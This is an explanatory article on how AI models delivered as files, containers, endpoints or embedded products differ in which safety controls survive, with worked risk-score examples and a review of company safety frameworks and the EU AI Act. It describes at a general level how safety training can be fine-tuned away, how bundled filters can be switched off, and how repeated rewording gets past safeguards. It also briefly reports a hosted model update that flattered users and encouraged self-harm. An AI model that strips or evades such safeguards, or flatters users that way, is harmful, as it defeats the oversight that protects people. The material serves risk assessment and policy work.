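# AI model files, containers, hosted endpoints and embedded systems: what is being assessed for safety, and which controls each allows

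## Model files, containers, hosted endpoints and embedded systems

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a neural network, a large calculation that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Its architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, determine the output for a given input. A company that has trained such a model can publish the weights as a model file for anyone to download, or offer a container, which packages the model with the software that runs it. It can also keep the weights on its own servers and take requests over the internet through a hosted endpoint. A manufacturer can build the model into a larger product, such as a car or a robot, where it becomes part of an embedded system.

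A model file, a container, a hosted endpoint and an embedded system can all use the same weights. They still differ in safety because many of the measures that stop a chatbot from doing harm are in separate software, and whoever runs that software can change it or leave it out. A test result for "the model" may therefore apply to the weights alone or to the weights plus protective software that a person who downloads the file doesn't receive.

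### One model in four forms

Take an invented language model called Alder, with about 20 billion weights.

As a file, Alder consists of those weights and a description of the architecture. It has no window to type into and no program that answers requests. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which sets out how the chipmaker NVIDIA rates the risk of its AI products, describe model files in general this way: code and learned parameters, without an interface or serving infrastructure. Such files can be surprisingly small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that the company released for download. The smaller has 20.9 billion weights, takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. The larger has 116.8 billion weights, takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. (OpenAI got them this small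 by rounding most of the weights to 4.25 bits each, a technique that engineers call quantization.)

A user who downloads Alder holds the weights and chooses where to run them, perhaps on a laptop or a rented server. The developer sees none of the questions or answers. It can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working and users don't have to switch.

Alder's container adds the missing serving software, which includes a program that loads the weights onto a processor, accepts requests and returns text, along with the libraries it needs. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its containers, which it sells under the name NIM, lists an API layer (the part that other programs connect to), a server layer, a runtime layer and a model "engine". The weights are a separate component and need not come with the container. NVIDIA documents an early version that downloads the model from the company's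 registry when the user first starts the container. NVIDIA's *Model-Free NIM* ships without a model, and the user supplies one.

With a container, the computation usually runs on the user's processors, and the weights are stored on the user's disk. The supplier may notice a download from its registry, but the user's questions stay on the user's machine unless someone has set up the software to report them. Updates work much as they do for files, with the supplier publishing a new version and the user deciding whether to install it. A supplier can also put a safety filter in the container. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools well worth releasing alongside a model, but trivial for anyone who has the model to disable.

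A hosted endpoint gives the user only a network address. Alder's developer, or another company with a copy of the weights, runs the model in a data centre. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, prints the command for calling a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Apart from a few optional settings, the command contains an address, a key that identifies the account, the name of the model and a prompt. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output. The host holds the weights and receives every request. It can close an account between requests. It can also replace the model or adjust the software around it between requests, and the user may not notice.

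Alder is one component of the home robot. It turns a spoken request into a list of steps, and other software turns the steps into movements. The package also includes cameras, motors and any limits on speed and force the maker has set. If the robot carries Alder's weights on a chip in its body, the owner has them at home but probably can't access them. The maker sees only what the robot reports and can change Alder only through a software update. If the robot instead sends each request to an endpoint, the host receives the words and perhaps a picture of the kitchen, and it can replace Alder with another model overnight without touching the robot. The robot maker, who is responsible for what the arm does, may be an ordinary customer of that host.

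### Fine-tuning, system prompts and filters

Three ways of shaping a model's behaviour come up constantly, and they sit in different places.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It changes the weights, so every copy of the resulting model file includes its effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a general model that a developer trains further on radiological images. Developers also fine-tune models for safety. OpenAI, for example, trained its downloadable models to refuse a wide range of requests. Others can undo this safety training with more fine-tuning, even unintentionally. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training.

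Fine-tuning sometimes leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the new weights in a small add-on called an adapter. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) counts an adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained weights and does nothing by itself. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for poorly resourced clinics. The tool's makers trained an adapter and then merged it into the original weights, leaving only one file to hand over.

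A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's. The robot maker might write that Alder is a household assistant, that it should answer briefly and that it must never switch on the oven in an empty house. This text does not change the weights, and anyone who controls the serving software can rewrite it in seconds. OpenAI trained its downloadable models to rank system messages above those of the developer who builds the application, and the developer's messages above the user's. That ranking is in the weights but the system message is not, so a person who runs the file at home can write the instructions that the model ranks highest.

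A filter is a separate component that screens what goes into a model or what comes out. It may be a list of rules or a small trained model of its own. (In the latter case even Sun and colleagues, who set out to draw a clean line between models and the systems around them, allow that the filter may count as part of a model.)

### One request through a hosted endpoint

Suppose someone asks Alder, through its developer's endpoint, which of the cleaning products under the sink are dangerous to mix. The host might handle the request like this:

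1. **Account check.** The server reads the key that came with the request, confirms that the account is in good standing and checks that it has not exceeded its allowed number of requests. Some hosts also establish who the customer is, a practice that banks call "know your customer".
2. **Input filter.** A classifier scores the text for signs of harmful intent. This question should pass. A request for the most effective way to fill a room with toxic gas may stop here, in which case Alder never processes it.
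3. **System prompt.** The host's software puts the operator's instructions in front of the question.
4. **Model.** Alder computes an answer, one token at a time. Whatever training has put into the weights takes effect at this point, including any tendency to refuse.
5. **Output filter.** Another check screens the answer before the user sees it. It can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent.
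6. **Log.** The host records the exchange, or facts about it. Staff or software can later look for patterns that no single request reveals, such as one account trying forty wordings of the same forbidden question, and can then suspend the account, which takes effect at the account check.

Casper and colleagues describe identity checks, misuse monitoring, filters and enforcement of usage policies as the usual controls for hosts. Simkin and colleagues list usage logging, rate limits and restrictions on input and output for NVIDIA's endpoints. Bengio and colleagues find that developers' approaches differ widely and that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, which is the reason for having several layers. A filter that misses one harmful request in ten gives poor protection alone, but better protection when combined with a second filter and a model trained to refuse such requests,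 provided they do not all miss the same ones.

### The same request to a bare file

Now the same person downloads Alder and asks the same question on a laptop. The account check, input filter, output filter and host's log are gone. Only the model's own calculation remains, along with a system prompt if the user writes one.

Running the model on a laptop instead of through the endpoint hardly matters for the question about cleaning products, and the answer will probably be much the same. The lack of a log may even be an advantage. Bengio and colleagues list among the benefits of downloadable models that users can keep sensitive data on their own devices, and a clinic has good reason to want that. The change matters more for the request for toxic gas, because the laptop lacks the endpoint's filters and the chance that someone will read the log. Only the trained refusal remains, and the user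 can remove that by fine-tuning.

Even the download may involve no check on who is asking. The public registry that serves Aletheia's weights requires no credentials. The installation script verifies the file's exact size and format, which protects the clinic from a broken download but does nothing to prevent misuse.

OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that once the weights are released, it can neither add protections nor revoke access, and that some businesses will need to rebuild the protections included in its hosted service. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its downloadable models, which users were downloading more than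 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Such a site can delete a file, which deters casual users, but existing copies remain.

The protective measures that remain after a model is downloaded are those that act on the weights before release. OpenAI removed hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, from the training text for its downloadable models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. Users cannot switch off such measures as they could a filter, but further training on the missing material could restore some of what the developer left out. Experiments would have to determine how much effort that takes.

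### Controls and residual risk

A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm or makes the harm easier to detect. The filters, the account check and the log are controls, and so are a trained refusal and a robot's speed limit. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. NIST, the US standards agency, uses nearly the same words in its glossary entry *residual risk*.

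Simkin and colleagues attach numbers to the idea. Their score for a hazard is

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is rated from 1 to 4 and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for worse cases, so the total lies between 1 and 64. In one example, hostile prompts lead a model to produce disinformation, and the initial risk is 49. Blocking toxic prompts reduces the frequency, a rate limit slows the onset, and a hidden watermark in the output makes detection easier. The residual risk is 5.

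The example is a template, not a measurement. No combination of the permitted ratings yields 49, since the possible scores jump from 48 to 64, but a close reconstruction shows how the calculation works. If the hazard is rated 4 for frequency, 2 each for duration and onset, 2 for detectability and 1 for predictability, the score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. If the three controls reduce frequency to 1, onset to 0.5 and detectability to 1, the score falls to 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5.

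If the user has the bare model file instead, nobody stands between the user and the model to block prompts or limit their rate. If the watermark is in the weights and survives, the score is 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. If the host's software was adding the watermark, the score returns to 48. These scores are only as good as the ratings behind them, which are judgements. The direction of the change is the same whatever the exact ratings, so a residual risk score from a hosted product cannot simply carry over to the downloadable version.

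### How complete the product is, and who runs it

Ranking the four forms on a single scale, from the file at the open end to the robot at the closed end, mixes up two questions.

These forms differ in how complete the product is and in who runs the model, and neither determines the other. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the first difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is an AI system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A model file is far from a usable product, a container is closer, and a robot is a complete product. Whoever runs the model holds the weights and can see the requests.

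Aletheia is a complete system that takes a clinician through the steps of a diagnosis on a local web page. It runs entirely on the clinic's own computer, using a compressed version of the model that keeps about 98% of the quality at 31% of the file size. The endpoint that Willison called is much less complete, since it only takes a prompt and returns text, and it runs entirely on a host's machines.

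| | The user runs the model | A host runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with or without serving software | gpt-oss as a file; a NIM container | Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's endpoint |
| Complete system | Aletheia; a robot that carries Alder's weights | ChatGPT; a robot that calls Alder's endpoint |

Systems in the right-hand column also differ in how much access they allow. In the survey by Bengio and colleagues, the image generator Midjourney v7 is available only through its own application, Claude 4 also accepts requests from other companies' software, and GPT-5 can be fine-tuned by customers through the endpoint. Fine-tuning through the endpoint lets customers change the model's behaviour without holding the weights, and the host can inspect the training data first.

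A single model can also occupy several cells at once. NVIDIA's *Language NIMs* page offers selected models from its hosted catalogue as downloadable containers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October 2026 that the model was available through apps and an endpoint, and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were out. The model has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at the 4.25 bits per weight that OpenAI used, the file would be about 1.5 terabytes, which is too large for a laptop and would fill about nineteen 80 GB processors. Most people will presumably keep using the model through an endpoint, though other companies can now host one too. Until the weights were released, a filter on Moonshot's servers covered everyone who used the model. It now covers only Moonshot's own customers,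 and any other company that hosts the weights decides for itself whether to have a filter.

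## Which controls each kind of product allows

Before rating a model's risk, assessors have to settle which product they are rating. NVIDIA faces this question because it publishes model files, sells containers, runs trial endpoints and supplies AI for cars and robots. In the company's risk assessment, Simkin and colleagues determine which controls count based on the type of product.

### NVIDIA's four product types

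Their test is whether the product is a system, meaning a set of integrated components that takes input from users or the outside world and delivers a complete service, typically for a clear purpose. Model files and containers are not systems, because a customer still has to build an application around them. The AI in a robot or a car does count as one, since the product needs no further integration.

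The kind of product determines where engineers can apply controls. NVIDIA organises its design work with a V-model. Down the left side, engineers break a design into progressively smaller requirements, and up the right side they test each one. An embedded system has three Vs, one each for the system, the model and the training data. A file or container has only the model and data Vs, because NVIDIA doesn't know what the customer will build. For these products, NVIDIA's engineers can filter the data and train the model to refuse some requests. They can also list the model's known weaknesses and their assumptions about its use in the model card, a public fact sheet. They can't count a speed limit on a robot arm as a control, because the customer may never build the arm.

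Endpoints are assessed partly as model files and partly as systems. Simkin and colleagues accept that an endpoint with a chat window could count as a system, because it takes input, processes it and returns output. But they don't treat it as a normal system, because it has no clearly defined use and cannot influence its environment. The engineers therefore document assumptions and limitations in the model card, as they would for a file, and also include controls on the surrounding software in the assessment, such as usage records and rate limits.

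The point about undefined use seems right for most endpoints, because a host often can't tell whether a customer is building a homework helper or a tool for sorting hospital patients.

The point about the environment is weaker now that many models can call tools. The endpoint may still return only text, but the model affects the world if the customer's software treats that text as an instruction to send an email or make a payment. Someone then has to assess the model and software together, and under NVIDIA's scheme that is the customer who combined them.

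A container can include a prompt filter that is separate from the main model and its training data. In their sample risk table, Simkin and colleagues list prompt blocking as a control on "input data" and only rate limiting as a control on the system. Under these labels, a filter in a container could lower the container's risk score even though the user can switch it off. Simkin and colleagues give no separate rule for controls that the user can remove.

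They accept that a download leaves fewer opportunities to reduce risk, but they do not accept that a model always carries more residual risk than a system. That is reasonable, because a downloadable program that counts boxes on a shelf can be safer than a self-driving car with every available control.

Before scoring a product in detail, NVIDIA gives it a risk category from 1 to 5. Engineers rate the product's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes its category. Retail use rates 1, healthcare 3 and defence 4, while a wide range of undefined capabilities rates 5. Category 4 products need approval from the head of a business unit, and category 5 products need approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. None of the ratings depends on whether users can download the weights, so a text generator for a bank would be in category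 2 as either a file or an endpoint.

Engineers can move a model from category 5 to 4 by testing it under defined conditions (its operational design domain) and then technically restricting it to those conditions. NVIDIA can enforce this restriction on its own endpoint, but a user who has the model file can usually remove it.

NVIDIA does not appear to have replaced this assessment, which has applied since August 2025. NVIDIA's *AI Trust Center* describes Halos, a safety system for vehicles and robots, but no later assessment of frontier models. Simkin and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had no frontier models under development, but in March 2026 the company launched a coalition of AI labs to develop open, frontier-level models (NVIDIA, 2026), and on 4 June it released the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA advertises this model as having "frontier-level intelligence", but it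 may still fall outside the 2025 definition, under which a frontier model must exceed the most advanced models in existence. Under that definition, a company can release the weights of a very capable model that does not count as a frontier model, provided a competitor has a better one.

### How the scoring works

In the risk formula from the previous section, frequency stands for likelihood, duration plus speed of onset gives severity, and detectability plus predictability gives observability. Engineers choose from these ratings:

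| Factor | Lowest rating | Middle ratings | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability: 1 | Low: 2; medium: 3 | High: 4 |
| Duration | Transient: 0.5 | Intermittent: 1 | Permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual: 0.5 | Rapid: 1 | Instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect: 0.5 | Hard to detect: 1 | Latent fault: 2 |
| Predictability | Localised: 0.5 | Uniform: 1 | Random: 2 |

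Because the formula multiplies its three parts, controls on different parts reinforce one another, and halving all three divides the score by eight. But the frequency scale is very compressed, and its ratings cannot go below 1. A filter that makes a common hazard a thousand times rarer can therefore reduce the score to a quarter of what it was at most.

The scores also don't measure how badly a hazard hurts people. A robot that wipes the only copy of a photograph and a robot that kills its owner both cause permanent, instantaneous harm, so both get the maximum severity of 4. The preliminary category partly makes up for this by rating healthcare above retail, but it applies to the whole product, not to each hazard. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact figure for a single risk gives little insight, and that the scores are meant for comparing models and types of risk. The scores are probably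 most useful for showing which controls a product has lost when it moves from one form to another.

### A worked example

This example and its ratings are invented. Suppose people use Alder, the language model from the previous section, to mass-produce false news stories before an election. An engineer rates the hazard 4 for frequency, because many people will try it. She rates duration 1, because false stories come in waves, and onset 2, because the model can write thousands at once. She rates detectability 2, because readers can't tell who or what wrote the stories, and predictability 1. With no controls, the score is 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 36.

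Alder's developer now offers the model through an endpoint with three controls. A prompt filter cuts frequency from 4 to 2. A rate limit makes stories appear gradually instead of in a sudden burst, which cuts onset from 2 to 0.5. The serving software adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that a detector can recognise, which cuts detectability from 2 to 0.5. The residual score is 2 × (1 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 1) = 4.5.

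Then the developer releases the weights with the prompt filter as an optional extra. The rate limit no longer applies because there is no host to enforce it, and the watermark is lost because the user's own software now selects the words.

| Version of Alder | Likelihood | Severity | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Hosted, with all three controls | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
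| Downloaded, prompt filter left on | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Downloaded, prompt filter removed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |

For deliberate misuse, 36 (the score without the filter) is a better measure of the download's residual risk than 18 (the score with it). The developer supplied a filter, but a newspaper that leaves it on was never likely to flood an election with false stories, and the people who want to will take it off. A score with the filter on makes more sense for accidents, such as an honest user getting a harmful answer without asking for one, because that user has no reason to remove it.

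The hosted score also has a weak point, because its frequency rating of 2 is justified only if the filter stops enough of the people who try to get around it. Tests on real endpoints are the only way to establish whether it does.

### Which controls survive a download

NVIDIA does not require a fixed set of controls, because it makes too many kinds of model for one list to suit them all. Its engineering teams choose their own controls, with closer oversight for riskier products. Simkin and colleagues group the options by the part of the score they reduce, so readers can see which parts a supplier can still affect after a download.

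Many of the options for reducing how often harm occurs are filters. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source filtering toolkit, can check a user's input, the course of a conversation, the documents the model retrieves, the tools it calls and its final output. For NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which generate video, a keyword blocklist and a trained classifier screen the prompt, another classifier checks the finished video, and a further filter blurs faces. These filters all run outside the model, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. NVIDIA also filters known child sexual abuse images out of its training data, and the effects of that remain in the weights when they are copied.

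Watermarks make a hazard easier to detect, but NVIDIA leaves it to downstream developers to add visible ones, such as a logo on an image. A supplier can make a hazard more predictable by limiting the inputs a model accepts, blocking web browsing and other tools, preventing the model from working through long tasks by itself, or prohibiting certain uses in the licence. In a downloaded model, every control except the licence depends on the user's cooperation, and the licence works only if someone discovers a breach and acts on it.

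Supplying a model as a download weakens the controls on severity more than any others. To shorten an incident, Simkin and colleagues suggest reducing access when misuse is detected, returning to an earlier version or discontinuing the model. To slow an incident down, they suggest identity checks, caps on requests, gradual expansion of access and human approval for high-stakes decisions. Nearly all of these work only if the supplier runs the model or at least controls access to it. The user of a downloaded model can still require human approval, as a careful hospital probably would, but the supplier can't enforce it.

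The table below lists the main controls. "Supplier" means whoever provides the product, such as the model's developer, a host or a robot maker.

| Control and where it applies | Who can apply it | Who can remove it | Can the supplier change it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering: all forms | The developer, before training | Nobody can switch it off, but anyone who can train the weights can try to restore the missing knowledge | Only with a newly trained version, which a host can swap in and a file's user can ignore |
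| Safety training: all forms | The developer, or a downstream developer who trains the model further | Anyone who can fine-tune the model | Only with new weights, which a host can swap in and a file's user can ignore |
| Bundled filters: containers, endpoints, embedded systems | The container supplier, host or product maker | The container's user, the endpoint's host, or the product's maker and sometimes its owner | At once on an endpoint; elsewhere through an update, which a container's user can decline |
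| Licence terms: all forms | The supplier | Only the supplier, though users can break them | For new versions and customers; usually not for copies that people already have |
| Identity checks: endpoints, some downloads and connected products | The host, download site or product maker | Whoever runs the check; someone with a copy can also pass it on unchecked | Yes for accounts; for downloads, only for future ones |
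| Rate limits: endpoints, some embedded systems | The host or product maker; users can limit their own copies | Whoever controls the serving software | At once on an endpoint; through an update in a product; not on a user's own copy |
| Logging: endpoints, some embedded systems | The host or product maker; users can log their own copies | Whoever controls the serving software | At once on an endpoint; through an update in a product; not on a user's own copy |
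| Account closure: endpoints and connected products | The host or product maker | The host or maker, though a banned user may open another account | Yes, but closing an account does not affect downloaded copies |
| Patching: all forms | The supplier writes the patch; users install it on their own copies | A host can reverse it; users can decline it or go back to the old version | Yes on an endpoint; otherwise the supplier can only offer another patch, unless a product updates itself |
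| Withdrawal: all forms | A host can close the endpoint, a site can delete the file and a maker can recall the product | Anyone who kept a copy can go on using and sharing it | The supplier can restore access but cannot recall copies |
| Physical limits: embedded systems | The product maker | An owner with the right tools and skills | Software limits through an update; hardware limits through repair or recall |

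NVIDIA plans to restrict fine-tuning of frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its own fine-tuning service, so that customers can't freely train away refusals. This protects a model whose weights stay with NVIDIA, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use other fine-tuning software.

Cloud companies can provide some control over large models. According to NVIDIA, the full-precision version of Nemotron 3 Ultra needs at least eight of its B200 or H200 processors, or sixteen of the older H100s. Few people own that much hardware, so many users will rent it from a cloud company, which can check their identities and close their accounts. The company would normally see how much computing they use but not what they ask the model, so this control is much cruder than an endpoint's log. NVIDIA also offers a compressed version for smaller machines.

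### How other developers divide the controls

Most developers of frontier models divide their controls into those that protect the weights from theft and those that prevent misuse once people can use the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls these containment measures and deployment measures. Deployment measures include safety fine-tuning, filters and usage monitoring. This grouping works for a hosted model, because the developer can use all three. It works less well for a downloaded model, because the fine-tuning is part of the weights but the developer's monitoring does not come with them. Containment measures also no longer serve a purpose once the developer has decided to publish the weights.

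METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found deployment measures in all twelve and protection of model weights in eleven. The report warns that deployment measures work only while the developer has secure possession of the weights. This is true of account checks and rate limits but too strong for data filtering, which may still make a downloaded model less useful to an attacker for a while.

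The policies that METR quotes often list training measures, whose effects would remain if the weights were released, together with measures that would be lost. Amazon's safety measures include filtering training data, training the model to behave safely, screening inputs and outputs, and making the model resistant to harmful fine-tuning by customers. Microsoft lists trained refusals next to abuse monitoring and a gradual release to trusted users. xAI trains its models to be honest and also tells them in a system prompt not to deceive users.

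The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes required Anthropic to document how a model run by a partner company would meet its safety criteria, even if the partner used different safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy allowed for open release more directly. One of its examples of acceptable risk combined adequate deployment measures with a judgement that the benefits of releasing the weights outweighed the risks. Both companies have since revised their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1.

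These documents are commitments, but they are often vague. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step, or would take it "as appropriate", so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept their commitments. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company could do better or worse in practice. METR's comparison also found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of the policies, but not in NVIDIA's.

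OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to consider a model's release and distribution strategy when choosing safety measures. For manipulation, including influence operations like the one in the Alder example, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. With a downloadable model, OpenAI could still look for suspicious stories on public websites, but it would have no user account to close.

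Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, provides the clearest link between product form and testing. It distinguishes five kinds of deployment: internal use, release to a few vetted outsiders, a trial with a small share of users, a wide release in Meta's products without the weights, and publication of the weights. For closed deployments, Meta's testers assume an attacker who can send requests through an endpoint and use the best known tricks to get past the safeguards. For published weights, they also assume an attacker who can train the model further. They assume the same for endpoints that let customers fine-tune, so this assumption depends on whether an attacker can change the model's behaviour through training, not on whether the attacker has the file.

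Meta's testing depends on how it plans to release a model. If it is considering publishing the weights, it trains the model on material from the relevant dangerous field to find out how capable an attacker could make it. In cybersecurity, when a model reaches Meta's threshold for dangerous ability, the company tests it again with whatever system-level controls the planned deployment allows, such as filters, strict rate limits, identity checks and logging. An endpoint can have all of these controls but a published file cannot, so the second test may lower the hosted version's risk rating without changing the download's.

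Meta says it applies the same standards to open, API and closed deployments. If a model could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes Meta has defined, the company will release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". In one illustrative requirement, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous biological questions, and at least 40% of the time under each of a set of typical attacks. This test is informative for an endpoint, where attackers can only reword their questions. For published weights, Meta would also need to know how often the model refuses after an attacker has retrained it. The same model could therefore meet Meta's standard as an endpoint but fail it as a download. Meta commits to updating its published risk report if it moves a model from closed to open release.

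## How laws and standards separate models from systems

NVIDIA and Meta can each decide where a model ends and the product around it begins. Lawmakers have to set one boundary for everyone if they want to give some duties to the company that trains a model and others to the company that builds a product with it. The European Union's AI Act divides duties this way, using definitions that were already muddled when the EU adopted them.

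### Where the definitions come from

In March 2026, Sun and colleagues published a survey of definitions of AI models and AI systems. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of an AI model. The academic search covered only English, and some standards were behind paywalls, so the results lean towards Europe and other OECD countries.

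Most official definitions derive from work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that issues non-binding guidance. In 2019 its experts adapted a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the AI Act all drew on the OECD's work. The OECD in turn revised its definition of a system, partly to stay aligned with the EU.

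In the textbook, a model is the part of an AI that tracks what the AI can't observe, such as food going off in a closed fridge. The model predicts, and another part decides what to do. The OECD kept this division in 2019, describing a model that represented the system's surroundings and a separate "operational logic" that turned inputs into decisions.

When the OECD simplified its scheme in 2022, "AI model" replaced "operational logic" in the diagram, but the written definition still described a model as a representation. The OECD also wrote that a model interacts with its environment. Sun and colleagues object that a model only produces outputs, which something else has to act on. By 2024 the OECD also had to cover systems that learn by trial and error without a representation of the world, so it widened "model" to include any function that turns inputs into outputs. The survey finds five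 different descriptions of a model in that one document.

The wider meaning of "model" fits today's chatbots better than the old one. Alder, the invented language model from the earlier sections, doesn't represent anything in particular, and it generates its answers itself. But a complete system also turns inputs into outputs, so the wider meaning can't distinguish a model from a system. The OECD had stated that its definition of a system did not address liability, and EU lawmakers then built on that definition in a law that assigns duties.

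### A test for borderline parts

Sun and colleagues propose a narrower definition for neural networks. A model is the trained parameters (weights) and the architecture needed to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects them.

They count a borderline part as belonging to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Architecture is an exception: it isn't trained, but it counts as part of the model because the weights can't produce anything without it.

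| Part | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Training produces them |
| Adapter | Yes | It consists of trained weights and does nothing alone |
| System prompt | No | It is text, though a stored prompt can be part of the system |
| Retrieval database (documents the software looks up while answering) | No | It holds data, though it can be part of the system |
| Temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing words) | No | It is a setting that the operator can change |
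| Filter made of rules | No | It has no trained parameters |
| Trained filter | Sometimes | It has trained parameters, but may not be a core component |

The paper's answer of "sometimes" is weak for the trained filter, and a rule elsewhere in the paper seems to give a better one. Under that rule, several trained parts count as one model if they work together on a single output and can't do that job separately. A filter that scores prompts for signs of harm can work without Alder, so it looks like a second, smaller model in the same system.

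Endpoints are also hard to classify. An endpoint takes inputs and returns outputs through an interface, so under the proposed definition it is arguably a small system. Under the AI Act, however, an endpoint is one way to supply a model. NVIDIA's engineers had the same difficulty, and they assess endpoints partly as models and partly as systems.

Companies' own labels don't reliably show whether a document covers a model or a system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has published "system cards" since GPT-4. Anthropic also switched to system cards with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the product.

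The test classifies a part by what it is made of, not by who can remove it. A user with the files can detach an adapter in seconds, even though it counts as part of the model. Customers of a hosted chatbot can't change or remove its system prompt, which the test places outside the model. Sun and colleagues accept that definitions are useful to regulators only if they match real differences in control, and that regulators should revise or drop definitions that no longer do.

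### Models and systems in the AI Act

Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, models are essential components of systems but are not systems on their own. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

The EU's duties for models apply only to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for identifying them. Training must have taken more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the model must be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computation was used to train it.

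Suppose Alder's developer trained the model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and offers it in the EU. The developer must document the model for the authorities, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU also needs a representative in the EU.

More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models individually. Providers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Matching the most advanced models is enough under the EU's definition, whereas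 NVIDIA's definition of a frontier model required it to exceed every existing model.

The duties for systems depend mainly on what people use them for. EU lawmakers banned some uses, required chatbots to disclose that they are machines and set the heaviest duties for high-risk uses. They have now postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent changes, a new ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026. A supplier can breach it by leaving out reasonable safeguards. Read literally, the ban covers only systems, so it would not apply to a bare file of image-generating weights but would apply to an app built around the file.

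How a company delivers a model makes little difference to whether the model duties apply. *Recital 97* mentions software libraries, APIs (hosted endpoints), direct downloads and physical copies. The Commission adds cloud services, copies installed on a customer's own computers, and chatbots or mobile apps that contain the model. Alder's developer therefore has model duties whether it publishes a file or runs an endpoint. If it also sells its own robot with Alder inside, it has duties for both the model and the system.

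If another company makes the robot, the duties are normally split between the two companies. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, gives the similar example of a company that puts someone else's model into a chatbot under its own brand, with modest fine-tuning. That company is the provider of the system only.

There is an exception for models from abroad. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, and a robot maker sells a product there that contains the model, the Commission treats the robot maker as the model's provider. The robot maker would then have to document how the model was trained, even though the developer trained it.

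### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases a model as open source does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about copyright compliance or the data.

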